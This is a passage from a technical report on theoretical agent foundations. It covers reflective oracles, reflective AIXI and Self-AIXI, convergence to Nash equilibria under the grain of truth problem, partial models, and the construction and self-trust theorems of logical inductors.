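ξ dominates the true hypothesis, meaning that it gives every sequence, however long, at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. By a 1962 theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, the forecasts of ξ therefore converge to those of the true hypothesis with probability 1. AIXI adds planning by taking the action with the highest expected total reward under ξ, with later rewards given less weight.

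A program can approximate ξ from below by running the hypotheses for longer and longer, and AIXI's list of hypotheses consists of everything that a program can approximate in this way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that AIXI itself cannot be approximated in this way, so a world with a second AIXI in it is not on the list, and the convergence theorem does not apply there.

AIXI also treats itself as standing outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating the player. They examine an obvious repair, "joint AIXI", whose predictor treats the agent's actions as part of the sequence to be explained. Even in a very simple world, where each reward equals the action just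 taken, there are sequences of actions for which this predictor never becomes reliably confident of the next reward. But it takes an adversary to pick those actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose them itself.

Game theorists already knew this difficulty as the grain of truth problem, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. Each player has a list of strategies that the others might use, gives each a positive probability, and plays a best response to the mixture. The problem is to find a large list that also contains these best responses. Adding the missing strategies one by one may not work, because adding player 1's best response to player 2's list changes player 2's beliefs and hence player 2's best response, which may then be missing from player 1's list.

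Some small lists work. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one such list contains the strategies that cooperate until a chosen round or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. A best response to any mixture of these strategies is also on the list. However, this list covers only one game, which the players must know in advance. The list of all possible strategies fails because there are uncountably many, so no player can give each of them a positive probability.

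### A list that contains its own reasoner

The list now consists of all machines that consult one fixed reflective oracle. Since the oracle fills in the output of machines that never halt, every machine assigns a proper probability to each possible next symbol. Wyeth and colleagues show in three steps that a Bayesian agent that reasons over the whole list is also on it.

1. **The mixture.** Solomonoff's weights can sum to less than 1, and a program can only approximate them from below, so a machine cannot simply draw a hypothesis at random. Wyeth and colleagues instead define a machine Q that has access to its own code. Q uses the oracle to find π_Q(h), the probability that its own completed version gives to the history h so far. It then outputs the symbol a with probability Σ w_π · π(h)/π_Q(h) · π(a|h), where the sum runs over all strategies π on the list and w_π is the weight of π. Completion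 can only raise this probability. Multiplying by π_Q(h) therefore gives π_Q(ha) ≥ Σ w_π · π(ha), so Q dominates every strategy on the list. Q never runs its own code, so there is no infinite regress.

2. **The environment.** A player who models each opponent as Q can combine these models with the rules of the game into a single environment. A machine with the oracle can compute the probabilities of this environment to any precision.

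3. **The best response.** The machine can estimate the expected value V of each action, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, but no finite precision can show that two actions are exactly tied. To choose between a and b, it asks the oracle about an auxiliary machine that outputs 1 with probability ½(1 + V(a) − V(b)). The threshold is one half, so the oracle always answers yes if a is better and no if b is better. If they are tied it may answer at random, but then both actions are optimal.

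The best response is therefore a machine that consults the oracle, so it is on the list. An AIXI whose hypotheses are machines of this kind is called reflective AIXI, and researchers at MIRI described the first version in 2015. Leike and colleagues presented a solution to the grain of truth problem in 2016. According to the 2025 paper, which shares two authors with theirs, that work focused on players who explore at random and did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

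### What the players converge to

The first convergence theorem covers computable games that the same players repeat forever. Each player knows its own payoffs and sees every move, but need not know the other players' payoffs or even that those players are rational. If all players are Bayesians who model their opponents as Q, then for every ε > 0, with probability 1, their play from some time on closely resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by switching strategy.

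Matching Pennies shows why this is surprising. A Bayesian never needs to randomise, because some definite action is always at least as good as choosing at random. But two players who choose definite actions cannot both predict each other in this game, since the loser would switch. If the players care little about later rounds, the theorem implies that they end up choosing unpredictably between heads and tails, each about half the time. The randomness comes from the oracle, which can answer randomly when two actions are equally good.

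Earlier impossibility theorems seemed to rule out such results. John Nachbar proved that in games like this one, no list of strategies can meet four reasonable-looking conditions. One condition, purity, requires that for every random strategy on the list, the list also contains a deterministic strategy that only takes actions to which the random strategy gives more than some fixed probability. The oracle-based list is consistent with Nachbar's theorem because it violates purity. If we number the machines, the list includes a strategy that at step t asks the oracle what machine t would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic machine has some number t, and at step t this strategy gives no probability to that machine's action.

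The second theorem drops the assumption that players know the game. It covers any computable game, including one endless interaction without repeated rounds. Players may start out unaware that there are other players. Ordinary Bayesian players can fail here because they may believe exploring is too dangerous and so never discover their mistake. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling. The player draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best strategy for that environment until only a small fraction of the discounted future remains, then draws again. That fraction shrinks towards zero over time.

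For this to work, the Thompson sampler must be on the list. Wyeth and colleagues prove that it is, provided that the initial weights sum to 1 and a program can compute them to any precision. The probability that each player is within ε of a best response then tends to 1. With a limit-computable oracle, the strategies are limit computable too. These players explore more than their beliefs alone would justify, so this theorem applies less directly to rational agents than the first one.

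Both theorems also require a shared oracle. This assumption is easier to justify for an agent that predicts only itself, and Wyeth and colleagues apply their construction to such an agent as well.

### Agents uncertain about their own policy

Most planning agents work out their whole future course of action, but Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, plans just one step ahead and predicts its later actions. It has a mixture ξ over environments and a mixture ζ over the policies (rules for choosing actions) that it might be following. For each available action, it estimates the total reward if it takes that action now and then behaves as ζ predicts, and it picks the action with the highest estimate. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people do something similar, since we make plans without knowing what strategy we will end up following.

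ζ's predictions are sure to become accurate only if Self-AIXI's actual policy is on the list of policies it considers. Catt and colleagues assumed this but did not construct such a list. The machines that consult a reflective oracle provide one, because ζ can be the machine Q and choosing the best next action takes only the steps already described. With this list, Self-AIXI has consistent beliefs about its own policy.

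Self-AIXI still keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines them. Its agents consider "universes" that each generate both the agent's actions and its observations. A single mixture ρ over these universes provides both a self-model, ρ(action | history), and an environment model, ρ(observation | history and action). The agent updates on its own actions and observations, so its actions can be evidence about the world.

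This matters when the world contains similar agents. Suppose an agent plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In every universe it considers possible, both players make the same move. Its own cooperation is therefore evidence that the copy cooperates, and mutual cooperation is better for it than mutual defection, so it cooperates. Self-AIXI does not update its beliefs about the environment on its own action, and would defect. The agent that cooperates is following evidential decision theory, which picks the action with the highest expected utility given that the agent takes it. Many philosophers reject that rule because the agent's move does not cause the copy's move.

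Similar agents are also natural to expect under Solomonoff's weights. If an agent and part of its environment share code, one description can cover both, so the whole universe has a shorter description and a higher weight. The paper proves that under these weights, beliefs about the agent and beliefs about the environment are never fully independent. An agent that builds a successor from its own code could therefore learn about the successor by observing itself.

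The paper offers two ways to include such agents among their own hypotheses. One extends the reflective oracle from separate agents and environments to universes. The other replaces it with a "reflective universal inductor", an oracle that answers questions about one particular predictor, ρ, which is a mixture over all machines that consult this oracle. A machine can query whether ρ gives the next bit a probability above some threshold, and the oracle may again answer randomly if the probability equals the threshold. The paper proves that a consistent pair of oracle and predictor exists, but leaves open whether the pair is unique for each choice of weights.

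The inductor is closer to Solomonoff's original method because a machine that never produces its next bit contributes nothing to the forecast for that bit, instead of having the missing output filled in. But all agents that use the inductor must start from the same weights, and for each bit a machine outputs, it must fix a limit on its number of queries before making any. That limit rules out exact planning over an infinite future, so agents have to look a limited number of steps ahead and accept small errors.

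### Hypotheses made from the predictor's own forecasts

An agent whose forecasts influence the world needs hypotheses that refer to those forecasts. Kusum shows that the oracle-based list contains such hypotheses. Let ξ be the dominant predictor over binary sequences on this list. Any hypothesis that a program can compute from ξ's forecasts is also on the list, so ξ dominates it. Ordinary Solomonoff prediction lacks this property.

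Dominance then limits how much any such hypothesis can outperform ξ. A forecaster's score at each step is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. If a program of K bits turns the forecasts of ξ into the new hypothesis, the hypothesis's total score can exceed that of ξ by at most (K + C) ln 2 on any sequence of any length, where C is a constant.

Kusum's main use of this bound is for partial models, which describe only some aspects of the data. For example, a model might require every even bit to repeat the bit before it but leave the odd bits open. More generally, a partial model gives a computable lower and upper limit for the probability of a 1 after each history. To compare ξ with such a model, Kusum defines a hypothesis that takes each forecast of ξ and, if it falls outside the limits, moves it to the nearest limit. Let dₜ be the distance moved at step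 t. If the true process respects the limits, then

2 · E[d₁² + d₂² + …] ≤ (K + C) ln 2,

where K is now the description length of the limits. The distances therefore shrink to zero with probability 1. If K + C is 100 bits, for instance, the expected number of forecasts that miss the limits by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500 over an infinite future.

The reflective predictor learns the copying rule even if the process that generates the open bits is arbitrarily complex or is an adversary that reads the forecasts. Such an adversary can stop ordinary Solomonoff prediction, and also the predictor of joint AIXI, from learning the rule.

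A similar argument shows that ξ is calibrated. Suppose ξ repeatedly gives a 1 a probability of about 70 per cent, but 1s follow only 60 per cent of the time. A hypothesis that slightly lowers the probability of a 1 whenever the forecast is near 70 per cent would then build up an unlimited lead over ξ, which is impossible. So if forecasts near a given value keep recurring, the average gap between those forecasts and the outcomes tends to zero. Kusum proves this for every sequence, using weights that fall smoothly to zero at the edges of the chosen range. The guarantee compares well with the one for logical inductors, which assign changing prices to logical sentences. Without suitable feedback, their average error is only guaranteed to keep returning close to zero. But Kusum's predictor has an easier task, since it sees each outcome before making the next forecast.

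Kusum also asks whether the forecasts contain enough information to reconstruct every hypothesis on the list. A specially designed predictor's forecasts do, because after certain histories they store the probabilities of all the hypotheses. Any one sequence passes through at most one of these histories, so the predictor still dominates the whole list. It is unknown whether the original ξ also has this property.

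### Accurate prediction is not endorsement

These agents can represent themselves without paradox, and they have a form of self-trust about observations. Suppose an agent will eventually observe whether A happens, and for now learns only that its forecast for A tomorrow will be above p. Its current probability for A is then an average of possible forecasts that are all above p, so it is also above p. This holds for any Bayesian whose later forecasts come from conditioning on what it sees. The oracle lets the agent also consider hypotheses about worlds that respond to its forecasts. But the argument covers a mathematical claim only if the answer will arrive as an observation, so it is of little use for an agent that still has to work the answer out.

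An agent can have an accurate self-model and still not trust its own actions, because it would prefer a different policy. For example, someone who correctly predicts that they will sleep through their alarm has a reason to change something.

The ideal planner in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* finds the best plan using only its environment model, not its self-model. It assumes it will carry out the plan, without assessing whether its future self is trustworthy. The self-model later learns to predict the result.

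Agents that do consult their self-model can still go wrong through what looks like misplaced self-distrust. Suppose an agent can stay where it is and earn 0.5 a day, or move to a room where it earns 1 each day it pulls a lever and nothing if it does anything else. Its self-model gives a 90 per cent chance that, once in the room, it would never pull the lever. Moving then looks worth 0.1 a day, so the agent stays. Each day it correctly predicts that it will stay, and it never gets evidence about what it would do in the room.

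Catt and colleagues had conjectured that failures of this kind arise only for exotic lists of hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves this by showing that, for any fixed number of planning steps, there is a computable environment and a version of Solomonoff's weights for which the agent never converges to its best response, even though its true universe is among its hypotheses. The result covers Self-AIXI. The paper avoids the problem by letting the agent plan further and further ahead while its errors shrink to zero. Such agents converge to an equilibrium in which each does nearly as well as it can, according to its own beliefs.

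Accurate self-prediction also covers only the histories that occur. An agent deciding whether to rewrite itself needs to know what would happen if it did, but its forecasts about options it never takes may stay wrong forever.

Another limitation is that these agents have unlimited computing power. An agent with a successor's code and a shared oracle can look up the probability of each of the successor's choices. This conflicts with the Vingean principle that an agent should be able to trust its successor without such predictions. Kusum's partial models come closer to meeting this principle because they can constrain some of a successor's behaviour and leave the rest open. However, the predictor learns to respect those constraints through experience, while an agent about to build a successor needs to decide beforehand.

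Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, partly because a limit-computable oracle makes it possible to approximate. But they call its unlimited computing power its main limitation, and a serious one. They write that this makes it unclear how reflective AIXI treats recursive self-improvement, which they leave as an open research question. An agent with unlimited computing power gains nothing from extra speed, so the model has no obvious place for the successor that motivated the Löbian obstacle, a copy of the agent on faster hardware.

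## Building a logical inductor

Real agents have limited computing power, so they sometimes have to guess the result of a calculation. *Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, describes how an ordinary program can make such guesses. The program assigns probabilities to the sentences of a formal language and revises them every day, while a slow theorem prover runs alongside. The probabilities serve as prices in a betting market, and the program sets them so that no efficient betting strategy can win without limit.

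Betting arguments for the laws of probability go back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. Someone whose probabilities break those laws will accept a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, that loses money however things turn out. A reasoner with limited time can't avoid every Dutch book, because a bookmaker who had calculated the 87,653rd digit of π could take money from anyone who had not. "Logical Induction" (Garrabrant et al., 2016) therefore relaxes the requirement. It considers only betting strategies that a program can compute efficiently, and it rules out only winnings that grow without limit.

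### Theorems, prices and traders

A deductive process is a program that produces a finite set Dₙ of sentences on each day n, with each set containing the one before. For example, Dₙ could be all theorems of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. In the rest of this report, the sets contain only theorems of a consistent theory T, and every theorem of T eventually appears in one.

A market is a program that gives each sentence A a price Pₙ(A), a fraction from 0 to 1, on each day n. A share of A is worth $1 if A is true and nothing if A is false, so a price of 0.3 expresses a probability of 30 per cent. The market must buy and sell any number of shares at its own prices.

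A trader is also a program. On day n it outputs a strategy, in time that grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of n. The strategy is a list of sentences, each with a formula that uses the prices so far to calculate how many shares to buy. A negative number means a sale. The formulas may use prices, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the larger of two values, and division by values no less than 1, so the number of shares varies continuously with the prices.

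One simple trader compares the price of A with that of ¬¬A. If A is cheaper by 0.1, it buys a tenth of a share of A and sells a tenth of a share of ¬¬A. It profits from the discrepancy without estimating whether A is true. A trader only has to detect one kind of mistake in the prices, whereas each of Solomonoff's hypotheses has to predict the data.

### Exploitation

On any given day most sentences are still undecided, so the value of a trader's shares depends on which of those sentences turn out to be true. A "world" is any assignment of true or false to all sentences. It is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. A plausible world may make a theorem false if the process has not yet released that theorem, because ruling out such worlds would take reasoning that the system has not done.

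Let V(n, w) be a trader's cash on day n, counting money spent as negative, plus the value of its shares in world w. The trader exploits the market if the set of all values

V(n, w), for every day n and every world w plausible on day n,

has a lower bound but no upper bound.

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the process releases this sentence on day 11, the trader can lose at most $5 before then. From day 11 on, every share is worth $1 and the profit grows by 50 cents a day forever, so the trader exploits the market.

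A trader can also exploit a market by trading sentences that T never decides. Suppose it buys ten shares of A at 0.2 and ten shares of B at 0.3, for $5 in total, and the process then releases "A or B". At least one of A and B is now true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10, even if T can prove neither A nor B. If the market keeps offering these prices, the trader can repeat the purchase and its profit has no limit.

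A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is a logical inductor. The criterion allows a trader to win any finite amount.

### Theorems priced at 0.3

Consider a slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although T cannot prove this in general. Let Aₙ be the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". Aₙ is quick to write down, and running the program on input n gives a proof of it in T, but the run may take extremely long. Suppose the market prices Aₙ at 0.3 on day n and the process releases Aₙ on day 2ⁿ.

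Each share costs $0.30 and is eventually worth $1, so a buyer gains $0.70. But a trader that buys a share every day risks an ever larger loss. By day 1,024, the process has released the first ten sentences, which have earned the trader $7. The trader also holds 1,014 shares of unproved sentences, which cost $304.20. In a plausible world where all of these sentences are false, the trader has lost $297.20. This possible loss grows without limit, so the trader does not exploit the market.

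A more careful trader buys one share and waits until the process releases that sentence before buying another. After k proofs, with one more share still open, its holdings are worth between 0.7k − 0.3 and 0.7k + 0.7. It never risks more than 30 cents and its profit grows without limit, so it does exploit the market. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep pricing these sentences at 0.3.

A price of 0.9 is not high enough either, because the same trader would then gain 0.1 each time. For any small ε, a trader can buy a full share when the price is below 1 − 2ε, nothing when it is above 1 − ε, and a proportionate amount in between. If the price were below 1 − 2ε on infinitely many days, this trader would exploit the market. The price of Aₙ on day n must therefore approach 1, although the proof does not appear until day 2ⁿ. The same argument works for any sequence of theorems that a program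 can write down in polynomial time, however long their proofs are. *Logical Induction* calls this result provability induction.

For other sentences, 0.3 can be the right price. Suppose that three in ten sentences of some kind turn out to be true, and that no efficient method can identify the true ones. A trader who buys ten of them at 0.3 each gains 0.7 on three and loses 0.3 on seven, and so breaks even.

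### The algorithm

The criterion would be of little use if no market could satisfy it. *Logical Induction* gives an algorithm that does so for any deductive process. On day n it works as follows:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list of all efficient traders. No program can tell in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so each entry on the list pairs a program with a polynomial that serves as its time limit. If the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, it makes no trade that day.
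2. It makes a copy of each trader for every budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on. A copy with budget b stops for good once the trader's past trades could have lost b dollars in some world that was plausible at the time. Until then it scales down any trade that could take its total loss beyond b.
3. It adds the copies together into one combined trader, in which the copy of trader k with budget b has weight 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. The sum over all budgets is computable because copies whose budgets are too large to matter on that day all make the same trade.
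4. It tries lists of rational prices, one after another, until it finds one at which the combined trader's trades that day gain at most 1/2ⁿ in any world. These are the prices for day n.

The search in step 4 succeeds because every continuous map from a cube to itself has a fixed point, a theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer. Each point of the cube is a list of prices for the finitely many sentences that the combined trader might trade. The map adds to each price the number of shares that the combined trader would buy at those prices, then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. At a fixed point, the combined trader can buy a sentence only if its price is 1 and sell one only if its price is 0, so neither trade can make a profit. Rational prices close enough to the fixed point keep the possible gain below 1/2ⁿ, so the search eventually finds suitable prices.

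For example, suppose there are only two active traders. At price p, the first wants to buy 0.9 − p shares of A and the second wants to buy 0.6 − p. If neither is near the limit of its budgets, their copies have total weights of 1/2 and 1/4, so the combined trader buys

(0.9 − p)/2 + (0.6 − p)/4

shares. This is zero at p = 0.8. The first trader still buys at that price and the second sells, but their weighted trades cancel. Now suppose that sentences like A keep turning out to be true. Once the second trader has lost a dollar, its copy with a budget of $1 stops. That copy had half of the trader's weight, so 1/8 remains, and the price of the next such sentence rises to 0.84.

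No efficient trader can exploit these prices. The combined trader can gain at most $1/2 on the first day, $1/4 on the second and so on, which totals less than $1. The copies' weighted losses can total at most $2. If one copy had unlimited winnings, the combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of them, minus at most $2, and its winnings would be unlimited too. Since the combined trader gains less than $1, every copy's winnings must be limited. A trader that exploited the market would have unlimited winnings, but its losses would be limited, so a copy with a large enough budget would make exactly the same trades and also have unlimited winnings, which is a contradiction.

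### Why trades must vary continuously

The algorithm chooses today's prices by looking at how the traders will respond to them, so the prices and the trades depend on each other. Self-referential sentences make this circularity worse. Let X be the sentence "the price of X today is below 0.5", a counterpart of G that refers to prices. Suppose a trader could buy one share of X whenever its price is below 0.5 and sell one otherwise. It would buy X when X is true and sell it when X is false, so it would profit at any price the algorithm chose.

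A trader whose orders vary continuously can only approximate this strategy. For example, it might buy one share at prices up to 0.49, sell one share at prices from 0.51, and shift smoothly from buying to selling in between. It then makes no trade at exactly 0.5, so the market can set that price. X is false at 0.5, so a trader could profit by selling there, but a continuous strategy that sold a noticeable amount at 0.5 would also sell at prices slightly below, where X is true.

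In effect, traders see prices only to finite precision, a limit much like those in the reflection principle and reflective oracles. Those constructions needed Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to handle a discontinuity, but Brouwer's simpler theorem is enough here because the traders' strategies are continuous. *Logical Induction* also suggests replacing the prices traders see with random answers of "true" or "false", where "true" comes up with probability equal to the price. This would be closer to the reflective oracle.

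Traders can still detect patterns under this restriction, because the smooth part of a strategy can be arbitrarily narrow. A market that satisfies the criterion can therefore price sentences about its own prices along with all other sentences.

### Prices converge to a coherent distribution

The price of every sentence A converges to some limit P∞(A). If it instead fell below 0.4 and rose above 0.6 infinitely often, a trader could buy a share each time the price was low and sell it each time the price was high, gaining at least 0.2 per cycle. The trader would have to hold at most one share at a time, because otherwise it might buy ever larger batches and risk unlimited losses. With that limit, it would exploit the market.

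The limits also form a coherent distribution that gives every theorem of T probability 1. Suppose T proves that A and B cannot both be true, but the limiting prices are 0.3 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for "A or B". Once the prices are close to these limits and the process has ruled out A and B both being true, a trader can sell a share of "A or B" and buy one share each of A and B every day. Each round of trades brings in about 0.1 in cash, and the shares cancel in every plausible world. Similar traders enforce the other laws of probability.

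No computable distribution is coherent over a theory like Peano arithmetic, so P∞ is only limit computable. A program can calculate the prices for any given day, but they are only approximately coherent.

If T can neither prove nor refute A, then P∞(A) lies strictly between 0 and 1. To see why it cannot be 0, consider a trader that starts with $1 and buys one share of A when the price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, and so on. If the price tended to 0, the trader would buy unlimited shares for at most $1 in total. Some plausible world always makes A true, and in such worlds the shares would have unlimited value. The definition of exploitation counts these possible profits, so the price of A cannot tend to 0.

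In the limit, a logical inductor assigns probability 1 to every sentence Aₙ about the slow program above. But T cannot prove that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, so the limiting probability of that claim is below 1. The Gaifman condition therefore fails, as it does for the distribution of Christiano and colleagues. *Logical Induction* points out that no computable method with a coherent limit can meet the condition.

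The limit also compares well with Solomonoff's predictor. If we add to the language an endless list of new yes-or-no statements that T does not constrain, each sequence of answers is a sequence of bits. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, state that P∞ gives every finite sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives it. P∞ also gives positive probability to some infinite sequences that Solomonoff's predictor rules out, such as ones that encode a complete, consistent extension of Peano arithmetic.

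### Learning in a timely manner

A program can easily achieve a coherent limit for theorems alone by giving every sentence probability 0 until the theorem prover proves it, and 1 from then on. Demski published an algorithm in 2012 whose limit is coherent for all sentences. A logical inductor improves on these because its prices become reasonable long before the proofs arrive.

Let A₁, A₂, … be sentences and p₁, p₂, … probabilities, both of which a program can write down in polynomial time. A market assigns these probabilities in a timely manner if, for every ε > 0, there is a day N such that

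|Pₙ(Aₙ) − pₙ| < ε for every n > N.

Provability induction is the case where the sentences are theorems and each pₙ is 1. Pairing the nth sentence with day n is fairly arbitrary. If a program can list the sentences quickly, it can also list only the even-numbered ones or only the odd-numbered ones, so the market eventually learns them at two a day. The same reasoning extends this to any polynomial rate.

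Logical inductors also learn relationships between sentences whose truth they cannot yet determine. For the slow program, exactly one of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" is true for each input n. If the three prices kept adding up to 1.1, a trader could sell one share of each for a total of $1.10 and later owe only $1. The sum of the prices on day n therefore approaches 1, whatever the individual prices are. Similarly, given a sequence of sentence pairs in which T proves that the first sentence implies the second, the inductor learns to give the second a probability at least about as high as the first's.

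The prices match frequencies when there is no better pattern to find. One example is a sequence of claims that certain very distant digits of π are 7. If no efficient method, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a subset of these claims that is true more or less often than one time in ten, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches 0.1 as n grows. Each price later moves to 0 or 1 when the process settles the claim.

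Levine suggests applying this to an agent that meets an unfamiliar program. A proof-based agent learns nothing about whether the program will cooperate until its proof search succeeds, but a logical inductor can assign a probability to cooperation while the search is still running. An agent with a successor is in a similar position. If T can prove that each of the successor's actions is safe, and the sentences stating this are quick to write down, the agent becomes confident of each sentence without waiting for its proof. This confidence comes from experience with earlier sentences, so the agent does not need the implication □A → A, which Löb's theorem prevents T from proving in general.

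### The price of computability

The algorithm needs no oracle, but it is too slow to use in practice. Each day it may have to try an enormous number of price lists, and for each list it checks every combination of truth values for the traded sentences. Just 100 sentences have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. No polynomial-time trader can exploit the market, partly because its prices take far longer to compute than the traders' strategies. *Logical Induction* compares the algorithm's role to that of Solomonoff's method, which is uncomputable but has inspired practical ways of combining predictions. One could restrict the market to faster traders, such as linear-time ones, but it would then learn fewer patterns.

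Learning can be slow even when measured in trades rather than computing time. If trader k never risks as much as $1, the proof above limits its winnings after it joins on day k to 3 · 2ᵏ⁺¹ dollars. If the careful buyer of theorems at 0.3 is thirtieth on the list, it could therefore win about $6.4 billion, over roughly 9 billion purchases, before the price has to rise. A realistic list would probably place this trader much later.

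The criterion concerns only the long run. A logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if all its prices on day 23 were changed to 0. No algorithm can compute in advance how long its prices will take to become accurate.

The algorithm also cannot focus on a particular question. An agent that wanted to know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true could not direct the inductor towards sentences that bear on it. The procedure is fully explicit, but Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that how it updates its beliefs is not very transparent. Each price results from a search over the combined strategies of many traders, and it comes with no argument that another agent could check.

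## What a logical inductor believes about its own present and future beliefs

A program computes a logical inductor's prices, so arithmetic can express statements about them, and the inductor assigns prices to those statements too. *Logical Induction* proves theorems about what the inductor comes to believe about its own prices. The theorems cover its present prices first, then its future prices, and finally a form of self-trust.

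The theorems concern sequences of sentences A₁, A₂, … that a program can write down in polynomial time. The inductor considers Aₙ on day n. We write x ≈ y when the difference between x and y tends to zero as n grows, and x ≳ y when x falls short of y by at most an amount that tends to zero.

### Knowing its present prices

Let Sₙ be the sentence "aₙ < Pₙ(Aₙ) < bₙ", where a program can compute the bounds efficiently, if necessary from the prices themselves. Choose any efficiently computable tolerances δₙ > 0 that shrink to zero. The introspection theorem then guarantees errors εₙ, which also shrink to zero, such that:

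- if Pₙ(Aₙ) is inside the bounds by more than δₙ, then Pₙ(Sₙ) > 1 − εₙ
- if Pₙ(Aₙ) is outside the bounds by more than δₙ, then Pₙ(Sₙ) < εₙ

Suppose the bounds are 0.6 and 0.65 and the tolerance has shrunk to 0.001. If the price of Aₙ is 0.62, an inductor that has run long enough is almost certain that the price is between the bounds. If the price is 0.6004, which is within 0.001 of a bound, the theorem guarantees nothing. Armstrong's version of D3 has the same two tolerances, but here both shrink over time.

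The theorem holds because T can prove or disprove Sₙ by working through the market's calculation. A trader can use the price of Aₙ directly, without repeating that calculation. If the price is well inside the bounds and Sₙ is cheap, the trader buys Sₙ and waits for T to prove it. The theorem guarantees nothing about any single sentence, because the inductor first has to learn how sentences like Sₙ relate to its prices.

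The later theorems use expected values. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, the inductor's estimate on day n is

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) · [Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + … + Pₙ("X > (n − 1)/n")].

On day 10, an inductor certain that X is 0.35 gives the first four of these ten sentences probability 1 and the rest 0, so its estimate is 0.4. The rounding error shrinks as n grows. A simpler formula would add up the probabilities that X lies in each small interval, but an inductor that had not yet learned that X has only one value might then give an estimate above 1. With this definition, Eₙ("Pₙ(Aₙ)") ≈ Pₙ(Aₙ), so the inductor's estimate of its own current price becomes accurate.

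### Sentences about today's price

For any p strictly between 0 and 1, the diagonal lemma provides sentences Gₙ that T proves equivalent to "Pₙ(Gₙ) < p". By the paradox resistance theorem, Pₙ(Gₙ) tends to p. If the price kept missing p by some fixed margin, a trader could profit by buying when it was too low and selling when it was too high, as in the earlier example of a sentence about its own price.

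*Logical Induction* illustrates this with a friend who owns a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80 per cent. Your probability ends up so close to 80 per cent that you can't tell whether the scanner will find it above or below.

In the distribution of Christiano and colleagues, the sentence G had probability exactly 0.3 and was false. An inductor cannot set the price of Gₙ to exactly p every day, because every Gₙ would then be false and a trader could sell them all at a profit. Its prices have to fall slightly below p on some days and not on others. The fraction of true sentences so far keeps returning close to p, and no efficient trader can predict which sentences will be true.

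### Expecting no change on average

*Logical Induction* refers to later days using a deferral function f, which maps each day n to a later day f(n). A program must be able to compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n), so that a trader that made a purchase on day n can recognise day f(n) when it comes. Both f(n) = n + 1 and f(n) = 2ⁿ qualify. Below, m stands for f(n).

For any efficiently computable sequence of quantities Xₙ between 0 and 1, the inductor satisfies

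Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Eₘ(Xₙ)").

This is the theorem on expected future expectations. Applied to the truth of Aₙ, it becomes the theorem of no expected net update:

Pₙ(Aₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Pₘ(Aₙ)").

For example, suppose the inductor thinks its price for Aₙ is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3 on day m. Its price today is then about 0.6. If it can already predict the future price, it adopts that price now. An ordinary Bayesian expects new observations to leave its beliefs unchanged on average, and the inductor expects the same of further calculation.

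On day m, the inductor's estimate of Pₘ(Aₙ), its price for Aₙ that day, is fairly accurate. If its price for Aₙ and its estimate of Pₘ(Aₙ) differed predictably on day n, a trader could buy the cheaper one, sell the more expensive one, and reverse both trades on day m.

This condition is not enough for trust. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) describes an adviser who meets it and is always wrong. There are two possibilities, *a* and *b*, which you consider equally likely. The adviser's probability for *a* is 0.2 if *a* is true and 0.8 if *b* is true. Your estimate of that probability is 0.5, the same as your own probability for *a*, yet you would lose every bet you let the adviser choose. Trust also requires that high future probabilities go together with truth.

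### The self-trust theorem

A stronger theorem allows the inductor to weight cases by its future prices. Let w be a number from 0 to 1 that depends continuously on the prices up to day m. Then

Eₙ("Xₙ · w") ≈ Eₙ("Eₘ(Xₙ) · w").

If w is 1 in the cases of interest and 0 elsewhere, this means that in those cases the inductor's present estimate of Xₙ agrees with the estimate it expects to make later.

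For self-trust, w has to pick out the cases where the future price of Aₙ is above some threshold pₙ. A sharp cut-off would not be continuous, so *Logical Induction* uses a ramp of width δ:

- w = 0 if Pₘ(Aₙ) ≤ pₙ
- w = (Pₘ(Aₙ) − pₙ)/δ if Pₘ(Aₙ) is between pₙ and pₙ + δ
- w = 1 if Pₘ(Aₙ) ≥ pₙ + δ

The width can shrink as n grows. Let 1(Aₙ) be 1 if Aₙ is true and 0 otherwise. The self-trust theorem is

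Eₙ("1(Aₙ) · w") ≳ pₙ · Eₙ("w").

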